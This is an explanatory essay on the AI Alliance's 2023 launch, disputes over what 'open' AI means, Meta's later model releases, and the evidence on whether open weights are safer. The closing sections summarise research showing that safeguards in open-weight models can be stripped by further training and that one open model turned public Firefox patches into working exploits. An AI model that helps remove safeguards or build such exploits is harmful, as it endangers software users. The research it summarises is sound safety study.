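# The AI Alliance's 2023 founding announcement and its case for open AI

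## What IBM and Meta announced in December 2023

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that want to develop artificial intelligence in the open. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. They published a launch statement with a list of 57 organisations and several dozen quotations from those organisations' leaders. At the time, the firms behind the best-known AI systems kept them closed, partly to protect their business and partly, they said, for safety.

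### Models, weights and two kinds of release

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The language model behind ChatGPT is one. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, which determine what it produces for a given input. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. They can also alter it, for instance by training it a little further on their own examples.

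Open and closed developers disagree largely about who gets those files. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send questions and get back answers. Weiss (2023) wrote in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* that outside developers could use OpenAI's models only with OpenAI's permission. The developer of an open-weight model posts the files for anyone to download, as Meta did with its language model Llama 2, and gives up most of its control over the copies. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label, and people dispute what it requires.

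In the second half of 2023 governments and companies were arguing about this choice. In July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of the most capable models. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the announcement that all four published, reserved membership for organisations that build such models and did not mention releasing weights. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its section on published weights described substantial benefits to innovation but also security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult and report (Federal Register, 2023). Two days later Britain opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where open-source models were a point of debate, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit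 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In Brussels, negotiators were due to start the last round of talks on the EU's AI Act on 6 December, the day after the launch. They had still not settled whether to exempt some free and open-source components, O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. The deal they struck on 8 December exempted open-source models, except for those that regulators class as systemic or that go into high-risk systems, Agence Europe reported.

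### The text and its six objectives

In the launch statement on the AI Alliance's website, IBM and Meta call open and transparent innovation "essential". They argue that openness gives a wide range of researchers, builders and users the information and tools they need to use AI in ways that prioritize safety, diversity, economic opportunity and general benefit. The founders add that more collaboration will speed up innovation and help the community find and reduce specific risks before a product is released. They offer no evidence for either point, and they do not claim that closed development is unsafe.

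Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, said in an interview for TechTarget's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance to promote open AI* that for AI to be safe and trusted, "it needs to be open". This is a stronger claim than the one in the launch statement, which described openness only as helpful to safety.

The founders then announce that the Alliance "plans to start or enhance projects" under six objectives.

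1. Members will develop benchmarks (standard tests by which people compare models), evaluation standards and other tools for responsible AI, and will put together a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust. Annunziata told TechTarget that safety and trust came first and that a working group on them had already begun to meet.
2. They will advance open foundation models, including highly capable ones that work in many languages, that handle images or sound as well as text, or that serve science. The text mentions climate and education as problems such models might help with. When Weiss asked about the Alliance's aims, Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, pointed to an existing example: a model that IBM and NASA had trained on geospatial data and released, which can help to track deforestation or predict crop yields.
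3. They will support a wider range of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models train and run, by getting more people to contribute to and adopt the software those chips depend on. ITBusiness.ca pointed out that AMD, Intel and Cerebras, all members, had fallen far behind Nvidia, which held a near monopoly. Software that makes it easier to switch chips would plainly help them.
4. They will support AI skills and exploratory research around the world, and bring students and academics into work on important models and tools. IBM had separately committed about $100 million to university AI research over five years, according to Weiss.
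5. They will produce educational material for the public and for policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI and on "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules aimed at particular uses of AI and not at the technology as such.
6. They will launch initiatives that encourage open development in safe and beneficial ways, and hold events at which members show what they have done with open technology.

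The catalogue is the most definite item here. The founders give no dates, budgets or targets, and no member promises to release any particular model. The phrase "start or enhance" also allows the Alliance to count members' existing work as its own. The fifth objective in the launch statement is to inform policymakers, but IBM's people were more direct elsewhere. In *The future of AI is too important to be decided*, an essay for Fortune on the day of the launch, Gil (2023) lists advocacy towards regulators among the group's tasks. Annunziata expected a working group for public policy and advocacy.

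A passage headed "Who We Are" lists what members bring. Some make tools for testing models and building applications, such as the MLPerf benchmarks. Others are universities, science agencies, or makers of chips and cloud platforms. The founders also count among the members the makers of widely used software frameworks for building and training models, including PyTorch, and the creators of open models such as Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom. All of this existed before the Alliance did. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* credits the coalition with over $80 billion a year in research and development and more than a million staff, but those are the members' own totals, and nobody had pledged such sums to the Alliance.

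The founders promised member-led working groups on each of the topics above, a governing board, and a technical oversight committee that would advance projects and set common standards. Neither the board nor the committee existed on launch day. Gil told Weiss that the details were still open and that the structure might end up as an external non-profit. Joining did not commit an organisation to very much. Members would start and run their own projects, and others could join them as they saw fit, according to IBM's account in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (Lazzaro, 2023).

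### Who was on the list

Early press counts of the members vary. Bloomberg's *Meta, IBM Create Industrywide AI Alliance to Share Technology* (2023) reported that IBM and Meta were joining more than 40 organisations, while the published list has 57 names, including the two founders. About 25 are companies. These include the chip makers, older computing and electronics firms such as Dell, Oracle and Sony, and start-ups whose business depends on open models, such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Another 18 are universities, including Yale, Cornell, Berkeley, the University of Tokyo, ETH Zurich and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The list also includes public research bodies: CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), NASA, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Singapore's A*STAR. Most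 of the rest are non-profits that maintain shared software or standards, such as the Linux Foundation. The Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, is also a member.

The group was somewhat less broad than the number suggests. Red Hat has belonged to IBM since 2019, and one person, Travis Oliphant, founded and ran both Quansight and OpenTeams. It is also hard to tell what it meant for government agencies to be listed. PYMNTS asked them and got no immediate reply. The founders headed the list "Partners and collaborators", and NASA's chief science data officer, in the quotation, expressed enthusiasm for "efforts like the AI Alliance" but did not mention joining. The NSF's part is clearer. Its director wrote that the agency would work with the Alliance through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power, data and models. In his October order, Biden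 had told the NSF to launch the pilot within 90 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all missing from the Alliance's list. PYMNTS found no overlap between the Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, and noted that two leading academic centres, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, had not joined the Alliance either. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that is on the list, as ITBusiness.ca observed. The Forum's four companies had praised both the Partnership and MLCommons, another of the Alliance's 57 members, in the Forum's founding announcement.

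### What the text leaves out

IBM and Meta use the word "open" throughout the launch statement but never define it. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president of AI research, told Lazzaro that the Alliance did not yet have a view on the definition and that a working group should develop one.

The founders also do not name a competitor. Gil avoided doing so even in conversation, answering "You know who" when Weiss asked which "very small number of institutions" had dominated the past year's discussion of AI.

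The launch statement mentions danger only in general terms, such as "safety concerns" and "specific risks", and contains nothing about catastrophe. A month earlier, governments including those of the United States, Britain and China had signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Meta almost certainly knew about that discussion, since it was one of seven developers that published their safety policies shortly before the summit. A text for 57 organisations will tend to include only what all of them can accept, so the omission is weak evidence about what the founders believed. But it leaves their case without a reply to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had argued in April that a future system might be too powerful to make public (while granting,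 as O'Brien reported, that there were also commercial incentives against open source).

The launch's criticism of control by a few companies came mostly from member quotations and press coverage. Rohan Malhotra, the head of the insurance technology firm Roadzen, contrasted the Alliance with AI "tightly controlled by a few entities". CJ Desai of the software company ServiceNow saw "no room for a winner-take-all approach". Both remarks appear under "Member Quotes", after the founders' own text. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) went further than either, reporting that the Alliance thought closed developers were distracting people from immediate risks. The launch statement does not make that charge. Axios also reported that Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, called open innovation the best way to ensure safety. In his published quotation, Krishna is milder, crediting openness with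 AI's progress so far and hoping that an open ecosystem will drive an agenda underpinned by safety.

Meta's own statement was the most guarded. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that it is better to develop AI openly, but also that shared tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He told Axios that open research collaboration was the priority, whether or not it led to more open models. This wording left Meta, the group's largest publisher of open weights, free to stop releasing them.

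### First reactions

Most of the press treated the launch as a contest between companies. Weiss called it an apparent attempt to challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and, more recently, Amazon. The South China Morning Post's *Meta, IBM and Intel join alliance for open AI development* expected a clash with OpenAI and Google, which it described as seeing themselves as the responsible developers, whose full control of the technology kept it away from bad actors. O'Brien thought safety and the question of who would profit were both central to the disagreement.

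IBM did little to discourage this reading. In the Fortune essay, Gil wrote that IBM had spent six months bringing the members together, and he used the turmoil at OpenAI as his main illustration of what goes wrong when a few people and institutions shape a technology in relative secrecy. The essay ends by describing a fork in the road between "consolidated control" by a small number of companies and an open highway. IBM had begun preparing well before November, so OpenAI's crisis cannot have prompted the Alliance. Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs, was blunter, telling O'Brien that opponents of open source were engaged in "regulatory capture", meaning that they stirred up fear to get rules that would suit them. He compared this to Microsoft's old resistance to free rivals of Windows and Office.

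Some observers asked what the founders stood to gain. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington told TechTarget that, in what Shah called the cynical view, Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was now getting others to sign up with it. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, expected Meta to benefit more than IBM. Jackson told ITBusiness.ca that businesses would use Meta's models wherever somebody supported them, and that IBM would have no special advantage from hosting them because Microsoft's cloud already offered them. PYMNTS described the general business logic, in which a company gives away a model, lets outside researchers and developers improve it, and sells products and services built on it.

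In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, Wai Chee Dimock admired the range of members but doubted the two leaders, IBM and Meta. Dimock noted that within a day of the launch Meta had announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos, and suggested that "openness" could come to mean using people's data undisguised. Lazzaro also wondered whether the project would further benefit incumbents, but thought that members such as CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions provided some balance. That depended on how much say those members would have, which nobody could know on 5 December.

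Within six months, Meta no longer fit the picture of two opposed camps. On 20 May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that Meta and Amazon were joining. Meta could keep its model weights open, but according to the announcement it had to show that it was building or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into their development.

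## What "open" means in the statement

IBM's Sriram Raghavan left the meaning of "open" to a future working group. He told Lazzaro that he saw "different levels of gradation" in the word, and he wanted the group to define those levels, work out how to classify models, and decide which things developers should always have to open. The group does not appear to have published any such scheme. In an undated essay on its website, written in March 2025 or later, the AI Alliance gives a "working definition" of an open-source foundation model, which sets a single, fairly low level of openness. The model must come with its weights, the code needed to run it, a permissive licence and some documentation. The Alliance encourages developers to release their training data and training code too, but does not require either.

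### What a developer can open

Programmers write and modify ordinary software as source code, so publishing that code is most of what makes the software open. An AI model has no single equivalent. People can use and adapt a model with just its weights and the code to run them. To understand why it behaves as it does, they will also want the training data, for instance to see which languages it covers or whether it contained the questions on a benchmark. To build a comparable model from scratch, they would also need the training code, including the programs that filtered the data.

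The licence sets out what people may legally do with the files they download. Many developers leave it out. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* puts the share of "open" models without any licence at nearly 60%. (The Initiative, or OSI, is the non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998.)

A developer can also open the design process, so that outsiders help decide which data and languages to include and what the model is for. People can download the weights of both Bloom and Llama 2, but Bloom came out of BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, while Meta designed Llama 2 in-house, and most outsiders first saw it when it was finished.

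### The Open Source Initiative's definition

In October 2024, almost eleven months after the launch, the OSI published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. It starts from four freedoms that the free software movement had long claimed for programs: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, a developer has to provide three things.

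1. Information about the training data. It must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", in the wording that BigDATAwire (2024) quotes. JD Supra's *Opening up about AI* lists the parts: a complete description of all the data, a list of the public data and where to find it, and a list of the data that others can get from third parties.
2. The complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under a licence that the OSI has approved.
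3. The parameters, meaning the weights and configuration settings, under terms that the OSI has approved. The OSI says "terms" here because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, or what legal instrument would be needed to free them.

The dispute over the definition has mostly been about the first item, which a developer can satisfy without publishing all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives medical AI as an example in its FAQ. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it can describe them in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own. Many laws also allow developers to train on data but not to share it. According to the FAQ, developers must share whatever data they legally can, which is stricter than the definition's own wording as BigDATAwire reports it.

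Some open-source veterans rejected the result. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, called the AI version "flawed", according to The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). Meta had a different complaint, commenting that "there is no single open source AI definition", according to OSI slides in the Joomla Community Magazine.

The definition is also hard to apply. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems that their makers described as open, and most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. The Open Source Initiative took this as a reason to keep approving licences rather than certify individual systems, so no official body decides whether a particular model qualifies.

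### The four models that the founders named

IBM and Meta name four open models as the work of members: Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom. It would be unfair to blame the models for failing the OSI's definition of open-source AI, which did not yet exist. But one of its rules was already old in 2023, because the OSI's definition for software has always ruled out licences that forbid particular fields of use.

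| Model | Limits in the licence | Training data | Against the OSI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | List of banned uses; no using its output to improve rival language models; very large companies need Meta's permission | "Publicly available" sources, with no list | Fails on licence, data and training code |
| Stable Diffusion (first version) | List of banned uses | Subsets of LAION, a public list of links to captioned images | Fails on licence; the OSI's volunteers did not review it |
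| StarCoder | List of banned uses | The Stack, a published collection of permissively licensed code | Fails on licence; its successor, StarCoder2, would probably pass with other terms |
| Bloom | List of banned uses | ROOTS, a documented collection of texts, some of it available to researchers | Fails on licence; would probably pass with other terms |

None of the four qualifies, but some come much closer than others. Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom all have "responsible AI" licences, which ban a list of harmful or risky uses and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same bans. Bloom's licence excludes medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, so the Cleveland Clinic, a fellow member of the Alliance, could not use it to read patients' test results. The OSI objects to all such limits on principle, since a developer cannot foresee which uses will prove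 valuable. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* calls this position conservative, because a substantial share of freely available models carry these licences, and suggests that they may still offer a meaningful form of openness. That seems right for Bloom and StarCoder, whose makers disclosed far more than most.

Llama 2's limits also protect Meta's business. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) summarises the best-known limit, under which the model is free for companies with fewer than 700 million users. A larger company has to ask Meta for permission, which Meta can refuse. The clause counts monthly users just before the model's release, so it affects a handful of companies that were already that large and does not apply to a start-up that grew later. The ban on using Llama 2's output to improve other language models mattered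 more to most people, because it applied to university laboratories as well as to Google.

Meta was also vague about data. Its paper *Llama 2* (2023) argues that open release promotes transparency and draws on "the collective wisdom, diversity, and ingenuity" of AI practitioners, but it does not list the sources of the training text. Meta had listed them for the first Llama that February.

Llama 2's failure in the OSI's review adds little to this, because the organisers were in effect also using Llama 2 to test the definition. They wanted to know whether Pythia, a research model with full documentation, would still qualify under a draft that did not require the training data, while Llama 2 and two others would not.

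The Alliance's own working definition is a fairer test, but Llama doesn't easily meet that one either. The essay lists Llama first among its examples, yet it also calls for a "permissive license". Programmers normally use that phrase for licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow almost anything, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 is clearly more restrictive.

### The dispute over the label

Critics had attacked Meta's use of "open source" well before the launch. Lazzaro quotes an unnamed paper from the summer of 2023 that called Meta's open-source claim for Llama 2 "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The paper is very probably *Open (For Business)*, by David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, which appeared that August. Lazzaro's remark that "open" has become more a marketing term than a technical description closely follows a line in the paper's abstract.

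Widder, West and Whittaker grant that openness can let outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. But making a large model also takes computing power, data and much paid labour to label examples and rate answers, and offering it to millions of people takes data centres. A few companies own most of these resources, and releasing a model for free does not change that. Developers also depend on software frameworks from the same companies, chiefly PyTorch from Meta and TensorFlow from Google. When outsiders build with a company's framework, their work fits easily into its products, and the company gets improvements and trained recruits it did not pay for. On this view, open release can strengthen these companies, which can then cite their openness when they lobby against regulation.

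This is a good argument against the idea that openness is enough to spread power. It is a much weaker argument for closed models, whose owners have the computing power and also keep the weights. The Alliance's plans partly address the problem. Its work on chip software could reduce dependence on Nvidia, and the National Science Foundation's pilot is meant to give researchers access to computing. Meta had already transferred PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Still, nothing in the launch statement would enable a university to train a model on the scale of Meta's.

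Raghavan would presumably answer the complaint about labels by saying that openness comes in degrees, so Llama 2 is partly open rather than falsely open. The Linux Foundation, a member of the Alliance, did produce a scale of openness. Its Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes according to which components their makers release, and the OSI borrowed its list of components. A scale gives buyers more information than a yes or no, but it lets every maker on it keep calling its models "open". Lazzaro suspected that Meta, having fallen short of the old ideals of open source, was now trying to change them.

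Others reply that weights are what people need. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, finds that members judge openness by what they can do with a model, above all with its weights, and care less about formal definitions. Weights are most useful to people like these. An auditor looking for bias, or an author who wants to know whether a book was in the training data, would probably judge openness differently. The Alliance's essay supports the practical case by citing more than a billion downloads of Llama and tens of thousands of variants made by other people. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the variants are decent evidence that outsiders can do a lot with weights alone.

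The word also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, so a strict definition costs some developers money. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that neither the EU nor the OSI recognises Llama 2 as open source. In its essay, the Alliance warns regulators against "too-narrow definitions", which it says could leave cutting-edge AI in the hands of a few large companies. Meta, a founder whose model fails the strict test, clearly stood to benefit from that advice.

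### Meta's releases since the launch

However the Alliance defines "open", much depends on what Meta, its largest publisher of model weights, continues to release. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later he was less sure and cited the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

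In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, and kept it closed. Quartz (2026) called this a departure for a company that had built its AI identity around Llama, and said Meta hoped to open later versions.

It partly did so on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists it as a 30-billion-parameter model under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence meets the OSI's standard, which none of the four models in the launch statement met. To count as open source, however, a model also needs published training code and a full account of its data. Hugging Face still called Muse Glimmer "open source", while Meta used the more accurate "open-weight" on its page for developers.

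Zuckerberg published a long essay on the same day, *The Future Is for Everyone*. He argued that everyone else would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments, or "AI itself", controlled superintelligence. Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that he found it "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that the only safe course is to concentrate power in very few hands. This attacks closed developers much more directly than anything in the launch statement does. He also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026).

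Zuckerberg wanted Washington to ease restrictions on training data so that American open models could compete, and he opposed limiting access to foreign ones. He also defended distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's output. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden other developers to distil that model.

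Reports that day differed on whether Meta had also opened the larger Muse Spark 1.2. The headline of International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) suggested that it had, but the article said only that it would. Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two high-end desktop computers, and says that Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. The downloadable model is therefore a modified version of the one Meta launched in August.

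Meta says the licence has "limited commercial terms". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its yearly revenue passes $20 million, and that nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. Muse Spark Open therefore fails the OSI's definition for the same reason as Llama 2. The revenue threshold is also far easier to reach than Llama 2's limit of 700 million users, though it applies only to hosting firms.

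*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. In 2023 anyone could download the best language model Meta offered, but by late 2026 that was no longer true. Nick Clegg's statement at the launch promised nothing about weights, so Meta has not broken its word. But the Alliance cannot count on Meta, one of its two founders, to open its strongest models.

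## Does openness make AI safer?

IBM and Meta asserted in the launch statement that openness helps safety, but did not argue for it. The argument has to come from the launch statement with its member quotations, the Alliance's response to a US government consultation in early 2024, and a longer comment it sent later that year to NIST, the US standards agency. The argument consists of four claims: more people can find and fix faults in open models; shared tests and tools raise standards for everyone; spreading AI's capabilities is safer than concentrating them; and open weights add little to existing dangers.

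Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had already made the opposite case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023. They agreed that open release had done a lot of good in software and in most AI so far, but they thought the risks could outweigh the benefits for some of the highly capable models that developers might soon build. They also argued that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as by giving selected researchers access.

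### More people to find faults

The claim that openness makes AI safer comes from Meta's Nick Clegg, who wrote in his launch quotation that more people can work on safety when AI is developed openly. The AI Alliance went further in its comment to NIST, arguing that anyone can look inside an open model for vulnerabilities that might stay hidden in a closed one, and that models become safer when a wider community tests and refines them.

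The idea comes from open-source software and does not fully apply to AI models. A programmer who finds a flaw in source code can usually point to the lines that cause it and rewrite them. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. The Alliance concedes this elsewhere in the same comment, when it explains why developers cannot yet follow some of NIST's advice. It says that models learn from data, so "there is no program code to define the application behavior". A developer who retrains a model to remove a fault also cannot update the copies that other people have downloaded.

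Researchers do need model weights for some kinds of work, though. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report from the government consultation, lists research on vulnerabilities, on watermarks for AI output and on how models work internally. Universities and non-profits without their own models can do this research only if someone releases one. The same report warns that attackers can learn from such experiments how to exploit closed models, because these share some properties with open ones.

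Some checks also require more than weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told the government that openness lets people search training data for signs that a model is unsafe. Nobody outside Meta could search Llama 2's training data. The Alliance has good support for saying that open weights help people study how models fail in general, but much weaker support for suggesting that a particular model's faults will get fixed.

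### Shared tests and tools

In the first of their six objectives, the founders claim that openness makes AI safer. David Kanter of MLCommons, which runs widely used benchmarks, said in the AI Alliance launch quotations that he hoped such work would "make all AI safer for everyone".

Openness may well make AI safer, but safety tools do not require open weights. MLCommons told the government that standard benchmarks matter for both open and closed models. The Alliance also urged NIST to build on the evaluation practices of the Frontier Model Forum, which four developers of largely closed models had founded. MLCommons did argue that when weights, data and code are all open, outsiders can see what a safety benchmark really measures, without having to guess how a developer trained or tuned the model. But a few fully open research models would be enough for that, and nobody would have to release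 the strongest models.

### Spreading capability

In their launch quotations, Rohan Malhotra and CJ Desai objected to control by a few companies, but neither explained why spreading control more widely would be safer. The comment to NIST comes closer to giving a reason. It credits open models with reducing market concentration and "monoculture", in which many products rely on the same model and a single flaw can affect all of them at once. NTIA accepted that open weights might reduce monoculture, but noted that one very popular open model could create one too. As Widder, West and Whittaker argued, releasing weights also does not spread the computing power behind them.

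The more serious problem is that attackers can download the model too. Like legitimate users, they can adapt it for far less than it costs to train a new one. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. In software, both sides look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one first can fix it. Defenders in other fields may not have this advantage.

### What a release adds to existing danger

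Supporters of closed models worry most about three features of open weights. The developer cannot recall a release, because people who have the files can keep sharing them. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. And users can remove the safeguards it trained into the model. People find ways around the safeguards of closed models too, but the developers of those models can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and cut off accounts.

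The Alliance does not dispute the first two points. NIST's draft guidance had recommended that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour. The AI Alliance replied that this was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models" and that the organisations deploying a model were often better placed to reduce the risks. That is reasonable for a bank that builds its customer service on an open model, but it does not help when the person deploying the model is the attacker.

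The main reply to these objections is that they don compare open models with what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessing marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow. An open model adds little risk, for example, if it repeats dangerous information that a search engine already provides.

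*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant and colleagues, 2024) lists the six steps of their method. Cyberattack is a good example to work through. NTIA did not follow the steps in order, but its report has material for each of them as of mid-2024.

1. **Specify the threat.** Suppose that criminals with modest skills use an open-weight model to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. An intelligence agency with its own experts would be a separate case.
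2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Attack tools such as Metasploit were already free online, and for years such tools had been getting easier for poorly resourced attackers to obtain.
3. **Examine existing defences.** Defenders use the same tools to imitate attackers, and can then patch what they find.
4. **Look for evidence of what open weights add.** NTIA found this unclear. It thought the biggest gain in the near term might be in phishing and similar deception, and that hackers might not bother to replace methods that already worked.
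5. **Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition.** A model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too, but a larger number of attacks could overwhelm the police.
6. **State the assumptions and the uncertainty.** Nearly all the research was on models that developers had already released, so it gave little guidance about future ones.

In 2024, the marginal risk was therefore probably small for skilled hackers and unknown for others. This method is better than listing harms a model could cause. It also explains why people disagreed, since Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. They judged the risk of open weights to be low in some cases, but thought existing research was insufficient to settle whether open weights are safe overall.

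The comparison can also mislead when developers repeat it. Each open release becomes part of "what already exists", so the next, slightly stronger release again seems to add little risk. A long series of small steps could lead to a model that nobody would have approved at the start. NTIA saw part of the problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

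According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its response to the consultation, the Alliance asked for independent research on how to assess marginal risk, for good risk management, and for regulators to weigh the benefits of open models. These requests do not amount to saying that the marginal risk is small, so the Alliance's policy depends on the fourth claim more than the Alliance defends it.

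### The US government's answer in 2024

The consultation stemmed from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises on telecommunications policy, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights. It received 332 comments by its own count. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton urged it to focus on marginal risk, and suggested that agencies also consider marginal risk when they buy AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). By contrast, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models out of wide circulation.

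In July NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". To assess marginal risk, it compared open models with closed ones, powerful models with smaller models and other technology, and future releases with weights that were already public. It found that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be justified.

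NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, including by restricting access to some models. It wanted officials to track, among other things, the time between a new capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. It also admitted that officials might get the evidence to justify a restriction only after a dangerous model had been released.

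The AI Alliance welcomed the report as "forward-thinking" and quoted both its advice against restrictions and its call for monitoring. The Alliance did not mention that NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting weights later.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises the same basic objections about recall, safeguards and monitoring. It also says that open-weight models benefit research and business, particularly for people with fewer resources.

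The most encouraging research for the open side is on safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether developers could protect an open model by never teaching it dangerous material. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

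This weakens the objection that a user can always undo a safeguard, at least for knowledge that a developer can identify and leave out. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards. It is hard to see how filtering would work for cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software is so close to writing software.

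Cyberattacks are also the area where the evidence has changed most since 2024. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks. One simulated attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success on them does not show that a model could successfully attack a well-run company.

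AISI reported that safeguards did little to hinder its tests. Two other evaluations of GLM-5.2 had similar findings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI found the model refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks in its evaluation.

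*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) provided direct evidence, which NTIA had lacked, for the fourth step of the marginal-risk test. It tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's open code helped the attacker in this case, because each published fix showed where the flaw was.

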